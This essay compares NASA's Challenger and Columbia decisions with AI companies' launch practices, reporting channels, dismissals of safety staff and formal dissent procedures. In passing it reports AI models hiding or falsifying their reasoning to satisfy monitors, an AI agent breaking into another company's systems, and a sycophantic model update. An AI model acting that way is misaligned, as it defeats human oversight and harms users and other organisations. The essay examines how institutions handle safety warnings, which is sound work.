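The shuttle's two booster rockets were stacks of segments made by Morton Thiokol. Two rubbery O-rings, one behind the other, sealed each joint against hot gas. On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers in Utah heard that the temperature at the launch site in Florida might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. The coldest previous launch had been a year earlier, when the rings were at a calculated 53°F (12°C). After that launch, the engineers had found jet-black grease between the rings of two joints, a sign that gas had got past the first ring. They suspected that cold made the rings too stiff to seal in time.

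The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* reconstructs the evening before the launch from testimony. Late in the afternoon, a Thiokol manager in Florida telephoned a warning to the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters for NASA, and the two sides held a first telephone conference at 5:45 p.m. One Marshall manager came away thinking Thiokol was recommending a delay, while his superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought it was only raising questions.

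A larger telephone conference began at 8:45. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had inspected the black grease himself, explained why the cold worried him. When someone asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't, but that he knew the conditions were "away from goodness in the current data base". Someone else pointed out that gas had also leaked past a ring on a launch at 75°F (24°C). Boisjoly answered that the colder flight had leaked much more. Asked again for data, he said he had been trying to get some since October.

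Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, then advised against launching below 53°F. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one. He said such a limit might keep them from flying until April. Thiokol's booster programme manager, Joe Kilminster, still declined to recommend a launch and asked for five minutes to confer in private.

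The caucus lasted half an hour. Boisjoly showed his photographs of the grease again, and his colleague Arnold Thompson sketched the joint on a notepad, until both saw that they were not persuading anyone. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, said it was time for a management decision. By Boisjoly's account, Mason asked Lund to take off "his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Mason, Lund, Kilminster and one other manager then agreed to recommend launching. They reasoned that the first ring could survive three times the worst erosion seen so far, and that the second would seal if the first did not.

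Kilminster read out the new advice. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Late that night Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, about the ships that would recover the boosters. Mulloy did not mention the O-rings, because he considered the matter settled at his own level. Neither the launch director nor the head of space flight at NASA's headquarters knew that Thiokol had objected. Challenger took off the next morning at about 31°F (−1°C), and gas burned through a booster joint.

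### Proving that a launch would fail

Lund told the commission that Thiokol had always had to show NASA it was ready to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and he didn't notice the change until days later. But Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) quote a Thiokol engineer who thought the meeting was much like an ordinary readiness review, and Hardy said that nobody in their right mind would knowingly accept more risk to save a few hours. Lund and Hardy may both have been sincere, since the burden of proof can shift during a meeting without anyone proposing it.

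The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, saw why the engineers could not have met this burden. Boisjoly had been looking for proof that the seals would fail, but five of the six joints of that type held, so if he had "proved" that they would all fail, he would have been wrong.

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) later estimated the danger by fitting a logistic regression to data from 23 earlier launches. In its simplest form, the model is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bt*, where *p* is the chance of heat damage to the rings at temperature *t*, and a negative *b* means that damage becomes more likely as the temperature falls. They found strong evidence of a temperature effect. Most damage did not lead to disaster, so they also assessed the risk across the whole chain of failures. They put the probability of a catastrophic joint failure at 13 per cent or more at 31°F, and about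 2 per cent at 60°F (16°C).

These figures are uncertain, because 31°F is 22 degrees colder than any launch in the data. But if 13 per cent is roughly right, the launch would probably have succeeded, and even a perfect analysis would have shown a risk of about one in eight rather than certain failure. Hardly anyone would accept that risk for a crew. Waiting for a warm day would not have made the joint safe. If 24 flights each carried a 2 per cent risk, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 38 per cent.

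NASA heard another vague warning on the morning of the launch. Rockwell had built the orbiter, which carried the crew, and feared that ice on the launch pad might damage it. Its managers told NASA they could not assure that it was safe to fly. Aldrich took this as a reservation about a small extra risk. The Rogers Commission agreed that Rockwell had been ambiguous, but thought NASA seemed to be asking the company to prove the launch unsafe. The ice played no part in the accident, though one launch can't show that Rockwell was wrong to worry. Managers that day had two unquantified warnings about the cold and no easy way to tell which was more serious.

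### The dispute over the charts

Edward Tufte, an expert on the visual display of data, blamed the engineers' presentation in *Visual Explanations* (1997). None of their 13 charts plotted damage against temperature for all the flights. The charts gave O-ring temperatures for only two earlier flights, so the leak at 75°F seemed to refute the link between cold and damage. Tufte gave every flight a damage score and drew the missing graph, in which damage rises steeply as the temperature falls from 65°F to 53°F. He argued that nobody would have dared to launch with such a graph in front of them.

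His point about the missing flights is good. Someone who looks only at damaged flights sees damage in both cold and warm weather and may conclude that temperature is irrelevant. Including the undamaged flights shows that most warm launches had no trouble. The University of Waterloo uses the introduction to the statisticians' article to teach students the danger of judging a trend from part of the data.

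But the engineers didn't have the data for Tufte's graph, according to Robison and colleagues. Boisjoly had asked for the launch temperatures and other data in September 1985 and received nothing. Tufte also mixed air temperatures with ring temperatures, which could differ by more than ten degrees. And he combined several kinds of damage into one score, while the engineers mainly feared blow-by, in which gas rushes past a ring that has not sealed.

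Boisjoly was defending his own conduct in this reply, but a reader can check these factual points against the charts. The engineers also had some numbers. Thompson had squeezed a ring between two metal plates and then moved the plates slightly apart. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F for more than ten minutes. But four test rockets fired on the ground with rings at 47 to 50°F had not leaked.

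Tufte was probably right about what the charts needed, but the engineers probably couldn't have supplied it that evening, as he assumed. NASA was at least as likely as they were to find its own launch temperatures, and nobody at Marshall seems to have offered to look. A better graph probably would not have changed the decision anyway. The flawed charts initially persuaded Thiokol's managers to oppose the launch, and they changed their minds only after NASA, their customer, objected.

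Robison and colleagues suggest another reason why the case looked weak. The engineers believed that no shuttle should fly until somebody had found and fixed the cause of the leaks. They had made this argument to NASA in August 1985 and lost, so they asked for a temperature limit instead and chose 53°F, the lowest temperature they had experience with. Mulloy could reasonably ask what was special about 53°F. A tester whose company has rejected her main objection may make the same mistake and offer a narrower one that is easier to state but also easier to rebut.

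### How the engineers came to accept the damage

The Rogers Commission mainly blamed managers at Marshall who knew about the hazard and failed to pass the information on. NASA's history of the centre, *Power to Explore*, says that this interpretation has dominated discussion of the accident. The commission also concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their advice to accommodate a major customer. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued instead that managers and engineers had mostly followed the rules, and that together they had spent years deciding the damage was acceptable.

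Diane Vaughan called the gradual acceptance of a known anomaly because no disaster has followed the *normalisation of deviance*. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, hot gas eroded an O-ring by 0.053 inches, and engineers blamed a local fault in the putty that protected it. When soot appeared behind a ring in 1984, they calculated that such leaks would be self-limiting. They then supported a stronger leak test, although they expected it to let more hot gas past the rings. Even after the cold flight of January 1985, they judged the risk tolerable. Each time a flight came back with damage, they widened the range they considered normal.

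The main chart Boisjoly presented on 27 January came unchanged from an earlier briefing in Washington and included the reasons for continuing to fly. He told the commission that one of its test results had been his "comfort basis" for flying in normal conditions. By July 1985 he was warning his superiors in writing that a leak in the wrong joint could kill people. But Mulloy could answer him with a case for flying that engineers had helped to make.

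Vaughan's second idea, the *production of culture*, is how people at work come to share assumptions about what is normal. Under tight budgets and schedules, NASA and its contractors learned to see flying with known faults as ordinary engineering. They also learned to distrust arguments without measurements. On this account, Boisjoly's "away from goodness" argument failed a standard that most engineers in the meeting accepted.

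Her third, *structural secrecy*, means that an organisation's division of work can keep people from knowing what they need to know, even if nobody is hiding anything. In July 1985 Marshall formally restricted further launches because of the rings, and Mulloy then waived the restriction for six flights in a row. Aldrich did not know about the restriction or the waivers. He later found that the booster staff had not classed ring erosion as an anomaly, so it had never entered the log where he would have seen it.

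Vaughan explains the years before the launch better than the evening before it. Lund changed his advice within about an hour of hearing that his customer disliked it. Mason testified that Marshall's remarks made little difference to him, but Lund said they had made him wonder what he had missed. A shared culture may have made Lund's reversal easier, but the customer's reaction seems to have prompted it.

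### Columbia and the photographs

NASA repeated much of this 17 years later, as the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes. The design rules did not allow any of the insulating foam on the shuttle's fuel tank to come off in flight, but pieces did. Large ones broke away from one spot on about a tenth of the flights with usable pictures. Because the shuttles kept landing safely, managers came to see foam loss as a repair job between missions. The board's chapter comparing the two accidents, *History As Cause* (2003), uses Vaughan's phrase for this.

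In October 2002 a large piece of foam broke off the shuttle's external tank and damaged a booster. Managers had classed the earlier foam losses they knew of from the same spot as anomalies, which NASA had to resolve or show to be harmless before the next flight. This time they only asked for a study, and its deadline slipped until after two more missions, the second of which was Columbia's final flight. During that flight Linda Ham, who had attended the reviews, wrote that the case for continuing to fly "was lousy then and still is".

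Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, and about 82 seconds later a piece of foam the size of a suitcase hit its left wing. No camera had a clear view of the impact. Over the next few days engineers asked three times, through different managers, for the military to photograph the wing in orbit. Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, asked several managers, but not the engineers analysing the strike, whether they had a "requirement" for pictures. None of the managers said yes, and she had the request cancelled 90 minutes after NASA had made it.

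Those engineers then heard that they needed to show a "mandatory need". When investigators asked what this meant, most of the engineers shrugged. They had to show that the damage was bad before they could get the photographs they wanted for assessing it. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who had made one of the requests, wrote an email calling the refusal "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)". He printed it and showed it to a colleague but never sent it, because he did not want to bypass the chain of command.

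Managers also underestimated how useful a photograph might be. Ham told her team that they could not do much about any damage, but the board later described a rescue or repair that might have saved the crew. Nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know how good the military's pictures could be, and the board found no sign that anyone had tried to find out.

The engineers also made mistakes. They estimated the damage with a computer model called Crater, which its developers had tested on pieces of up to three cubic inches. The foam was about 400 times that size. Crater predicted a hole all the way through the wing's heat-resistant tiles, but the engineers discounted this because the model usually overestimated damage. They also concentrated on the tiles and did little analysis of the wing's leading edge, where the foam had made the fatal breach. They found no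 threat to the crew but stressed how uncertain they were.

So many people came to hear the engineers' findings on 24 January that some had to stand in the hallway. An hour later Don McCormack, who had heard the briefing, summarised it for Ham's team without the charts. He said there was "a lot of uncertainty". Ham asked whether no burn-through meant no catastrophic damage, only some tiles to replace, and he said it did. She then restated the conclusion as no issue for this mission. Nobody asked a technical question, and her restatement left out the uncertainty McCormack had mentioned a few sentences earlier.

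Ham was also due to help manage the next launch, which NASA's rules would delay if foam turned out to be a safety problem. NASA had promised to deliver a major part of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and by December 2002 the schedule had no slack left. The board concluded that this deadline had influenced many decisions in the months before Columbia's launch. It found that managers worried more about the foam strike's effect on the schedule than on Columbia. During the flight, they gave the engineers' concerns less weight than the need to keep to the schedule and their own belief that foam could not hurt the orbiter.

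### Which of these problems appear in AI companies

In April 2025 OpenAI's testers had much the same burden of proof as Thiokol's engineers. The company asked whether their subjective warnings were enough to hold back an update, so launching was the default. For catastrophic risks, Anthropic's rules now put the burden on the staff who say a model is well short of a danger threshold. NASA's normal practice also required contractors to show they were ready, so Lund's experience suggests that a written rule may not be enough unless someone in the meeting notices when the burden has shifted.

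OpenAI's testers also lacked numbers, but the company could have gotten them in a day by comparing HH with the previous version. Thiokol could not have run a full cold-weather test overnight. Columbia is therefore the closer parallel, because managers could have collected the missing evidence and chose not to. A company can reasonably ask a tester for data if it gives her the time and access to gather it.

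The reviewers who read the Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages faced a requirement a little like "mandatory need". They had to find "credible and imminent planning" before telling the police, even though it might have taken a police investigation to find out whether there was any. The comparison is limited because a false report to the police can harm an innocent person, while an unnecessary photograph of Columbia's wing would have used some fuel and a few hours of experiment time.

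OpenAI's releases also show hints of normalisation. The company launched GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.6 after both had done worse on self-harm tests, and promised to find out later why its online trials looked better. NASA had similarly put off its study of the foam until after the next flights. But OpenAI had some reassuring evidence from real use and published the bad results, whereas the board criticised NASA for relying on past success instead of proper testing. The main danger is that the next model could do as badly as GPT-5.6 and look acceptable simply because GPT-5.6 had caused no scandal.

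Evidence for the other mechanisms is thinner. The testers' complaint about HH may have been softened from "sycophancy" to "slightly off" before it reached the decision-makers, but the two published accounts leave this uncertain. Commercial pressure at OpenAI is well documented, but nothing public shows that a deadline forced HH's launch. The company also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned release. No public case shows safety advisers at an AI company reversing their advice under pressure, as Thiokol's managers did. Outsiders would struggle to detect such a reversal if the company kept only the final recommendation. Thiokol's fax to NASA recommended launching, and it was enough to reassure Marshall's director, who had heard that some people at Thiokol had initially advised against the launch.

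Investigators studied these warnings because people died, so the shuttle record is as lopsided as the AI companies' own. It shows how an organisation can mishandle a correct warning, but an AI company can't use it to estimate how often its testers' warnings will be correct.

NASA had clearer standards than AI companies do. It had stated in writing that the tank should shed no foam and that the loss of an O-ring seal could destroy the shuttle, so investigators could identify when managers waived a rule or reclassified a fault. AI companies have few settled limits on flattery or emotional dependence, so their standards can drift without anyone signing a waiver. This makes normalisation harder to detect.

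The biggest difference from a shuttle launch is that a company can withdraw a chatbot. OpenAI replaced HH within days, but nobody could call Challenger back after ignition. A company can reasonably launch an update with more doubt than NASA should have accepted, provided that the likely harm is small and reversible. Models that anyone can download don't meet that condition, nor do agents that might break into another company's systems, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. A company also has to notice a problem before it can respond by withdrawing a model. Columbia's managers declined to look at the wing during the shuttle's 16 days in orbit, and in early 2025 OpenAI's investigators were not yet searching ChatGPT conversations for signs of distress.

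## Reporting channels, retaliation and silence

Rodney Rocha, the NASA engineer who thought it irresponsible not to photograph Columbia's wing, wrote an email about it but never sent it. No release procedure can give weight to a warning that is never sent. Anthropic and OpenAI both have reporting channels for staff who can't settle a concern with their managers or are afraid to try. A tester will use one only if it accepts her kind of concern and she expects to do some good without losing her job.

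### Anthropic's channel for breaches of its policy

Anthropic's staff can report a suspected breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy under their own names or anonymously. In the policy, Anthropic promises that they can choose between the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, one of the recipients must be a board member. The officer's duties include both approving releases and handling reports of noncompliance, so without a second recipient, the person who approved a release might also judge whether the approval followed the rules.

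The company promises to investigate reports promptly, correct any breach it confirms, document the findings and protect the person who reported it from retaliation. It updates the board quarterly on all reports, including those it could not substantiate, and promptly tells the board about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk.

A separate noncompliance policy sets out the procedure. Anthropic's February 2026 revision, published on 24 March, added more reporting channels and a way to ask informally about a possible breach, which should help someone who is unsure whether what she has seen is one. AIWI, a group that campaigns for AI whistleblowers, says the policy is explicitly not a "complete" whistleblowing policy, because Anthropic handles other misconduct under separate rules that it had not published. Research partners and outside evaluation groups can apparently report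 under the policy too.

Formal and informal reports are both assessed by whether Anthropic broke its own policy. If the company has followed every step of its Risk Report procedure but a tester still thinks the model is unsafe, she has no breach to report. An investigator could truthfully find that the company had complied, and the model would stay in service.

She would have a claim if she could connect her worry to a broken promise. For example, the drafters might not have asked staff for feedback, or the company might have weakened a safeguard described in the Risk Report without recording the change. Anthropic shares the unredacted reports with at least 200 employees, so many people could notice a discrepancy.

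Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists two other channels: an emergency system for incidents of harmful use and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. Her concern belongs in the forum. But Anthropic promises an investigation and a report to the board for breaches, so a serious worry about a compliant model might get less formal attention than a minor procedural lapse.

This narrow scope is defensible. An investigator can usually establish whether a company followed a procedure, but to decide whether a model is safe, the investigator would have to repeat the work of the people who approved it, probably with less expertise.

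### OpenAI's channel for safety concerns

OpenAI (2026) accepts a much wider range of concerns under its *Raising Concerns Policy* of 12 January. The policy encourages staff to speak up about something that "feels off" if it might break a rule or create a serious risk. It defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith concern that a model, product or service could harm customers, other people or society, whether or not anyone has broken a rule. Its examples include misleading outputs and gaps in red-teaming or launch processes, so an objection like the one to HH would qualify.

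The policy also covers contractors and anyone else who provides services to OpenAI. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. AIWI had given OpenAI feedback on the previous version, and made this comparison before Anthropic revised its own policy in February.

At OpenAI, a report about safety goes to the Compliance team, which consults experts on the subject. They ask whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They can refer the matter to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee, or conclude that the right people are already dealing with it. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation.

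Asking whether a decision-maker knew about a warning is useful when nobody can yet prove the warning correct. In the case of HH, Compliance could have asked whether the person approving the launch knew what Model Behavior had written on Slack, without having to establish that the model was sycophantic.

It is less certain that reports will be handled quickly. OpenAI aims to reply to reports of misconduct within two business days, normally updates the reporter within 30 days, and may check later for retaliation. It sets no such deadlines for safety concerns, and promises anonymous reporters only that it will tell them when the review is over, by which time a model update could already be public.

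### Why employees say nothing

*Organizational Silence* (2000), by the management scholars Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken, proposes a theory of why employees who see a problem so often keep quiet, but reports no new data. Morrison and Milliken trace the silence partly to managers who dislike bad news and assume that management knows best, that employees are self-interested and that disagreement is unhealthy. Such managers keep decisions to themselves and create few ways for employees to report problems. Employees compare experiences and come to share the belief that speaking up is dangerous and not worth the effort.

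Anonymity reduces the risk of retaliation, but it doesn't help when testers stay silent because they expect to be ignored. A tester who has twice reported a fault and heard nothing may not bother a third time, even if nobody could identify her. Anonymity also offers little protection when few people could have written the report. If only two testers used a model in Tagalog, anyone who reads a complaint about its Tagalog answers will know that one of them probably wrote it.

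Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin later interviewed 40 employees for a study published in 2003. Of these, 34 recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. They most often feared being seen as troublemakers or complainers. The sample is too small to give a reliable rate, but it shows that people can keep quiet without expecting anything as drastic as dismissal.

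Amy Edmondson of Harvard tested a related idea in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999). She defined psychological safety as a team's shared belief that members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or asking for help. She studied 51 teams at an office furniture manufacturer, using interviews, observation and surveys. Members rated statements about their team, including one about whether it held mistakes against people, and outsiders who knew the team's work rated its performance.

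In Edmondson's study of work teams, those that felt safer were more likely to discuss errors and seek feedback, and teams that did these things performed better. Confidence in the team's ability did not predict this behaviour once she had accounted for how safe teams felt. Her data came from one company, and they were largely correlational, so good performance may also have made teams feel safer. Still, teams with the same employer and the same rules differed a good deal in how safe they felt. A tester's willingness to speak up may therefore depend more on her team leader than on the company's reporting policy.

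In an earlier study of hospital units, Edmondson found that better-led units reported more medication errors, apparently because nurses there were more willing to admit them. Anthropic's board faces the same difficulty in interpreting its quarterly updates, since a quarter without reports could mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody dared to report a problem. AIWI, which is campaigning on the issue, says it has evidence that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their employer's whistleblowing policy. If it is right, the absence of reports is poor evidence of safety.

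### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

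OpenAI has not said publicly what each of the dismissed safety team members did. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct and several violations. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to the Hugging Face break-in, which Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate, or to METR, the outside group that examined it.

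Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. He says the company told him, orally but not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He responds that talking to METR was his job. Korbak, Wang and Balesni set out their case in a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they write that the company was still developing its policies for the investigation while Korbak worked on it.

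Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models open to monitoring. According to the letter, he coordinated this work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

Wang's case is different. She says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She also says that she had permission to use the account for recruiting, that the IT department failed to remove her access when she asked, and that she told the executive within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message.

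*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI checked the three researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research. It also reports the researchers' statement that they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. Someone leaking secrets might well use disappearing messages, but so might someone who values privacy, and the setting also deletes messages that could clear an innocent person. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns lists using unapproved communication channels as possible misconduct. It is not publicly known whether that rule applied to these chats.

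Both sides may be sincere. Korbak could have told METR something OpenAI considered off limits while believing his job required it. OpenAI may also have evidence it cannot publish without revealing the information it wants to protect. Outsiders cannot judge from the public evidence whether the dismissals were fair. "Whistleblowers" is also a doubtful label, since by their own account Korbak and Balesni were cooperating with outsiders as part of their jobs, not exposing their employer.

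The three also argue that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. The public evidence for this is mainly their own statements, and they have a stake in the argument. But the claim is plausible whether or not OpenAI was right to dismiss them. Colleagues who deal with outside evaluators have learned that they could lose their jobs for overstepping a limit, but OpenAI has not publicly explained what the limit was.

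Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October. They asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to explain what the three had shared and why it justified dismissing them. Citing the New York Times, they also wrote that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

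The same day, Constantin reports, OpenAI announced that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. That supports the two employees, although monitors built after an incident have an unfair advantage in detecting it. The employees spoke up despite any fear they had, but if the report is right, the company put its schedule ahead of their concerns, which is the kind of experience that teaches people that speaking up is futile.

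### An earlier dismissal and two resignations

Early in 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow AI erotica on ChatGPT. According to KFGO, an American radio station that summarised a Wall Street Journal report, the company said she had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex, and she called this "absolutely false". Her objection had a precedent at OpenAI, which banned developers from making adult content with its tools in 2021. The fact that she was dismissed after objecting doesn't establish whether OpenAI was responding to misconduct or using the allegation as a pretext to remove a critic.

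Others have left in order to speak. In the same week, a researcher resigned from OpenAI over its advertising strategy and said in the New York Times that she feared it could manipulate users. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could become too powerful for humans to control. He was due to appear before the New York City Council on 5 October (*Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, The Straits Times, 2026). People who resign can no longer be fired, but they lose access to the models, so their knowledge of them soon goes out of date.

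### What employees told Axios

In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI described their worries to Axios. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees no longer believe the companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. The sources said these models had become difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Researchers also said the most advanced models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it to satisfy monitors.

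Some insiders think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models altogether. Insiders also debate whether to keep the strongest models for internal use. Several employees said that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared that executives would put profit before safety.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. It added that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

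The sources are numerous for a news story but few compared with the staff of two large companies, and the most worried employees are probably the most likely to talk to a reporter. Mills writes "many" but gives no number. The observation that a model is hard to control in tests deserves more weight than a prediction that nobody will ever learn to control it, because testers see the difficulty themselves. The companies had not released these models, so the doubts may already have been having some effect.

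Some OpenAI employees are also willing to give their names. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. But signing alongside hundreds of colleagues is much safer than being the only person in a launch meeting to object.

### What the law protects

Drew's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* explains that US federal rules forbid companies to retaliate against employees who report wrongdoing, and that California and the EU have added protections specific to AI. The California and EU laws differ in whom they protect and what those people may report.

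California's SB 53 protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, when they warn the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with authority to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the Act or that its activities, even if they break no rule, pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

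The Act therefore protects some judgements that Anthropic's noncompliance channel would not accept. It would protect a staff biologist who had good reason to think that an approved model could help someone start an epidemic and told the attorney general. But the danger must be specific, so a general feeling that something is wrong with a model does not qualify. It must also come from a catastrophic risk, which has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. The Act also does not cover contracted red-teamers unless the law treats them as employees.

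Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and update them monthly on any investigation. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. This burden of proof could decide a case in which the employer alleges misconduct. However, the Act does not list METR or Redwood Research as recipients, so it would not protect an employee merely for passing information to them.

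The EU's whistleblower directive covers many more people, and Article 87 of the AI Act applies it to reports of breaches of that Act. The European appendix to OpenAI's policy lists contractors, subcontractors, suppliers, former employees, job applicants and volunteers among those the directive protects. To qualify, they must have reasonable grounds to believe they are reporting an actual or potential breach of EU law, so a contractor who simply thinks a lawful model is unsafe does not qualify.

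She may be able to find a breach, though. The AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks from their most powerful general-purpose models, so if she reasonably suspects that a company ignored such a risk, she can report a suspected breach of that duty. The directive also protects people who go public, but only in limited circumstances, such as when the public is in imminent danger or an earlier report led to no action.

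Both laws give little protection to a contractor in California who believes in good faith that a model will harm its users but doesn't know of any broken rule or expect a catastrophe. OpenAI's own policy does cover her, but OpenAI decides how to apply it and can change it.

### Confidentiality and candour

AI companies have good reasons to keep secrets. A red-teamer's report may contain a working jailbreak, and safety reviewers read users' private conversations. If every employee could share whatever she thought relevant to safety, the least cautious employee would determine what got out, and nobody could take the information back. The dismissed researchers accept at least part of this argument, since they stress that they protected sensitive material.

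Companies can also use confidentiality to prevent legitimate complaints. In July 2024, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* described a letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission, America's financial markets regulator. The letter's writers alleged that OpenAI's agreements could penalise workers who raised concerns with federal regulators. OpenAI's current policy allows staff to report to regulators or Congress without telling the company first.

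Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. Confidentiality clauses can still stop them from disclosing evidence. A former tester may therefore be free to say that a model is dangerous but unable to show why, and listeners will find it hard to tell her from someone who is merely disgruntled.

A dismissal can greatly reduce the chance that a fault is reported, even if it makes each person only somewhat more cautious. If three testers notice the same fault and each independently has a one in five chance of reporting it, the company will receive at least one report about 49 per cent of the time. If each tester's chance falls to one in 20, that figure drops to about 14 per cent. Unproven warnings will probably disappear first, because a tester with a bad test result can point to it, while one with only a hunch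 has to rely on her own reputation.

OpenAI could not reasonably promise never to dismiss safety staff who mishandle information, but it could tell them in writing which rule they had broken and let the board's safety committee examine the evidence. Korbak and colleagues also asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The protocols for the four groups of assessors now working inside OpenAI may partly meet this request. But an employee who wants advice from a researcher elsewhere also needs to know the rules, and she will probably not ask if she has to guess them from her colleagues' dismissals.

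## Procedures that give dissent formal weight in other industries

NASA, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Toyota and the airlines specify in advance what happens when a worker objects. This goes further than promising not to punish a tester for speaking up, which doesn't oblige anyone to act on the warning. The procedures differ mainly in how much evidence the worker needs and whether work stops while the objection is considered.

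### NASA's technical authorities

The board that investigated the Columbia accident wanted engineers outside the shuttle programme to control its technical requirements and any waivers. *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023) cites the board's advice that these engineers should be funded directly from headquarters and have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA now has "technical authorities" for engineering, safety and health, who work alongside a project but answer to a separate chain of managers that leads up to the head of the agency.

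NASA (2023) requires project managers to get the technical authorities' formal agreement before accepting a risk to safety or to the mission. If the risk is to human life, the people who would face it, or their official representatives, must also agree. Under older guidance in NASA's *Waiver FAQs*, a technical authority's ruling on its own requirements binds the project unless the project wins an appeal.

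Anyone at NASA can also challenge a decision through a Formal Dissent. The two sides write down the facts they agree on and where they differ, then present their positions together to the next level of management. If the dissenter loses, she can appeal level by level as far as the Administrator. A manager who rejects her case must explain why to her and to the managers above. In June 2020 NASA told its centres to document every dissent, report it at least two levels above the original decision and keep a list of them.

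The dissenter needs a clear and sound rationale, and the rules exclude "vague or unyielding opposition". Roger Boisjoly could probably have met this standard before the Challenger launch, since he could explain why cold worried him even though he couldn't quantify the danger. OpenAI's testers could have met it by calling HH sycophantic, but not by saying that it felt slightly off.

NASA also allows a Formal Dissent only after someone has made a decision. Before then, it expects technical authorities to look for people who disagree and help them resolve the matter. An AI company could copy this fairly easily by assigning a senior person outside the product team to find uneasy testers before a launch meeting and help them work out what is bothering them.

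### The decision to bring Starliner home empty

NASA's procedure faced a hard test in 2024, after Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the International Space Station in June on its first crewed flight. Five thrusters failed on the approach, and the capsule temporarily could not move forward. It docked after four of the thrusters recovered. Boeing's engineers argued that they understood the fault well enough to bring the astronauts home in Starliner, but NASA's engineers met and did not agree. *Boeing And NASA Simply Cannot Get Their Act Together On Starliner* (Cowing, 2024) reproduces a report in which Ken Bowersox, NASA's head of space operations, said, "We heard enough voices that the decision was not clear."

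On 24 August NASA decided to bring the astronauts back in a SpaceX Dragon capsule instead. Its senior officials were unanimous, according to Supercluster's *Astronauts Will Return Home on Dragon After Starliner Mission Fails*. Starliner landed safely without them in September, but another thruster failed on the way down. The Space Review's *We failed them* quotes investigators who found that losing the one remaining backup would have killed a crew. So the astronauts would probably have survived the trip, but with very little margin.

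The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which advises NASA from outside the agency, concluded in its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) that the technical authorities had "an appropriate voice" and that NASA had demanded proof that a crewed return was safe, rather than requiring dissenters to prove it was dangerous.

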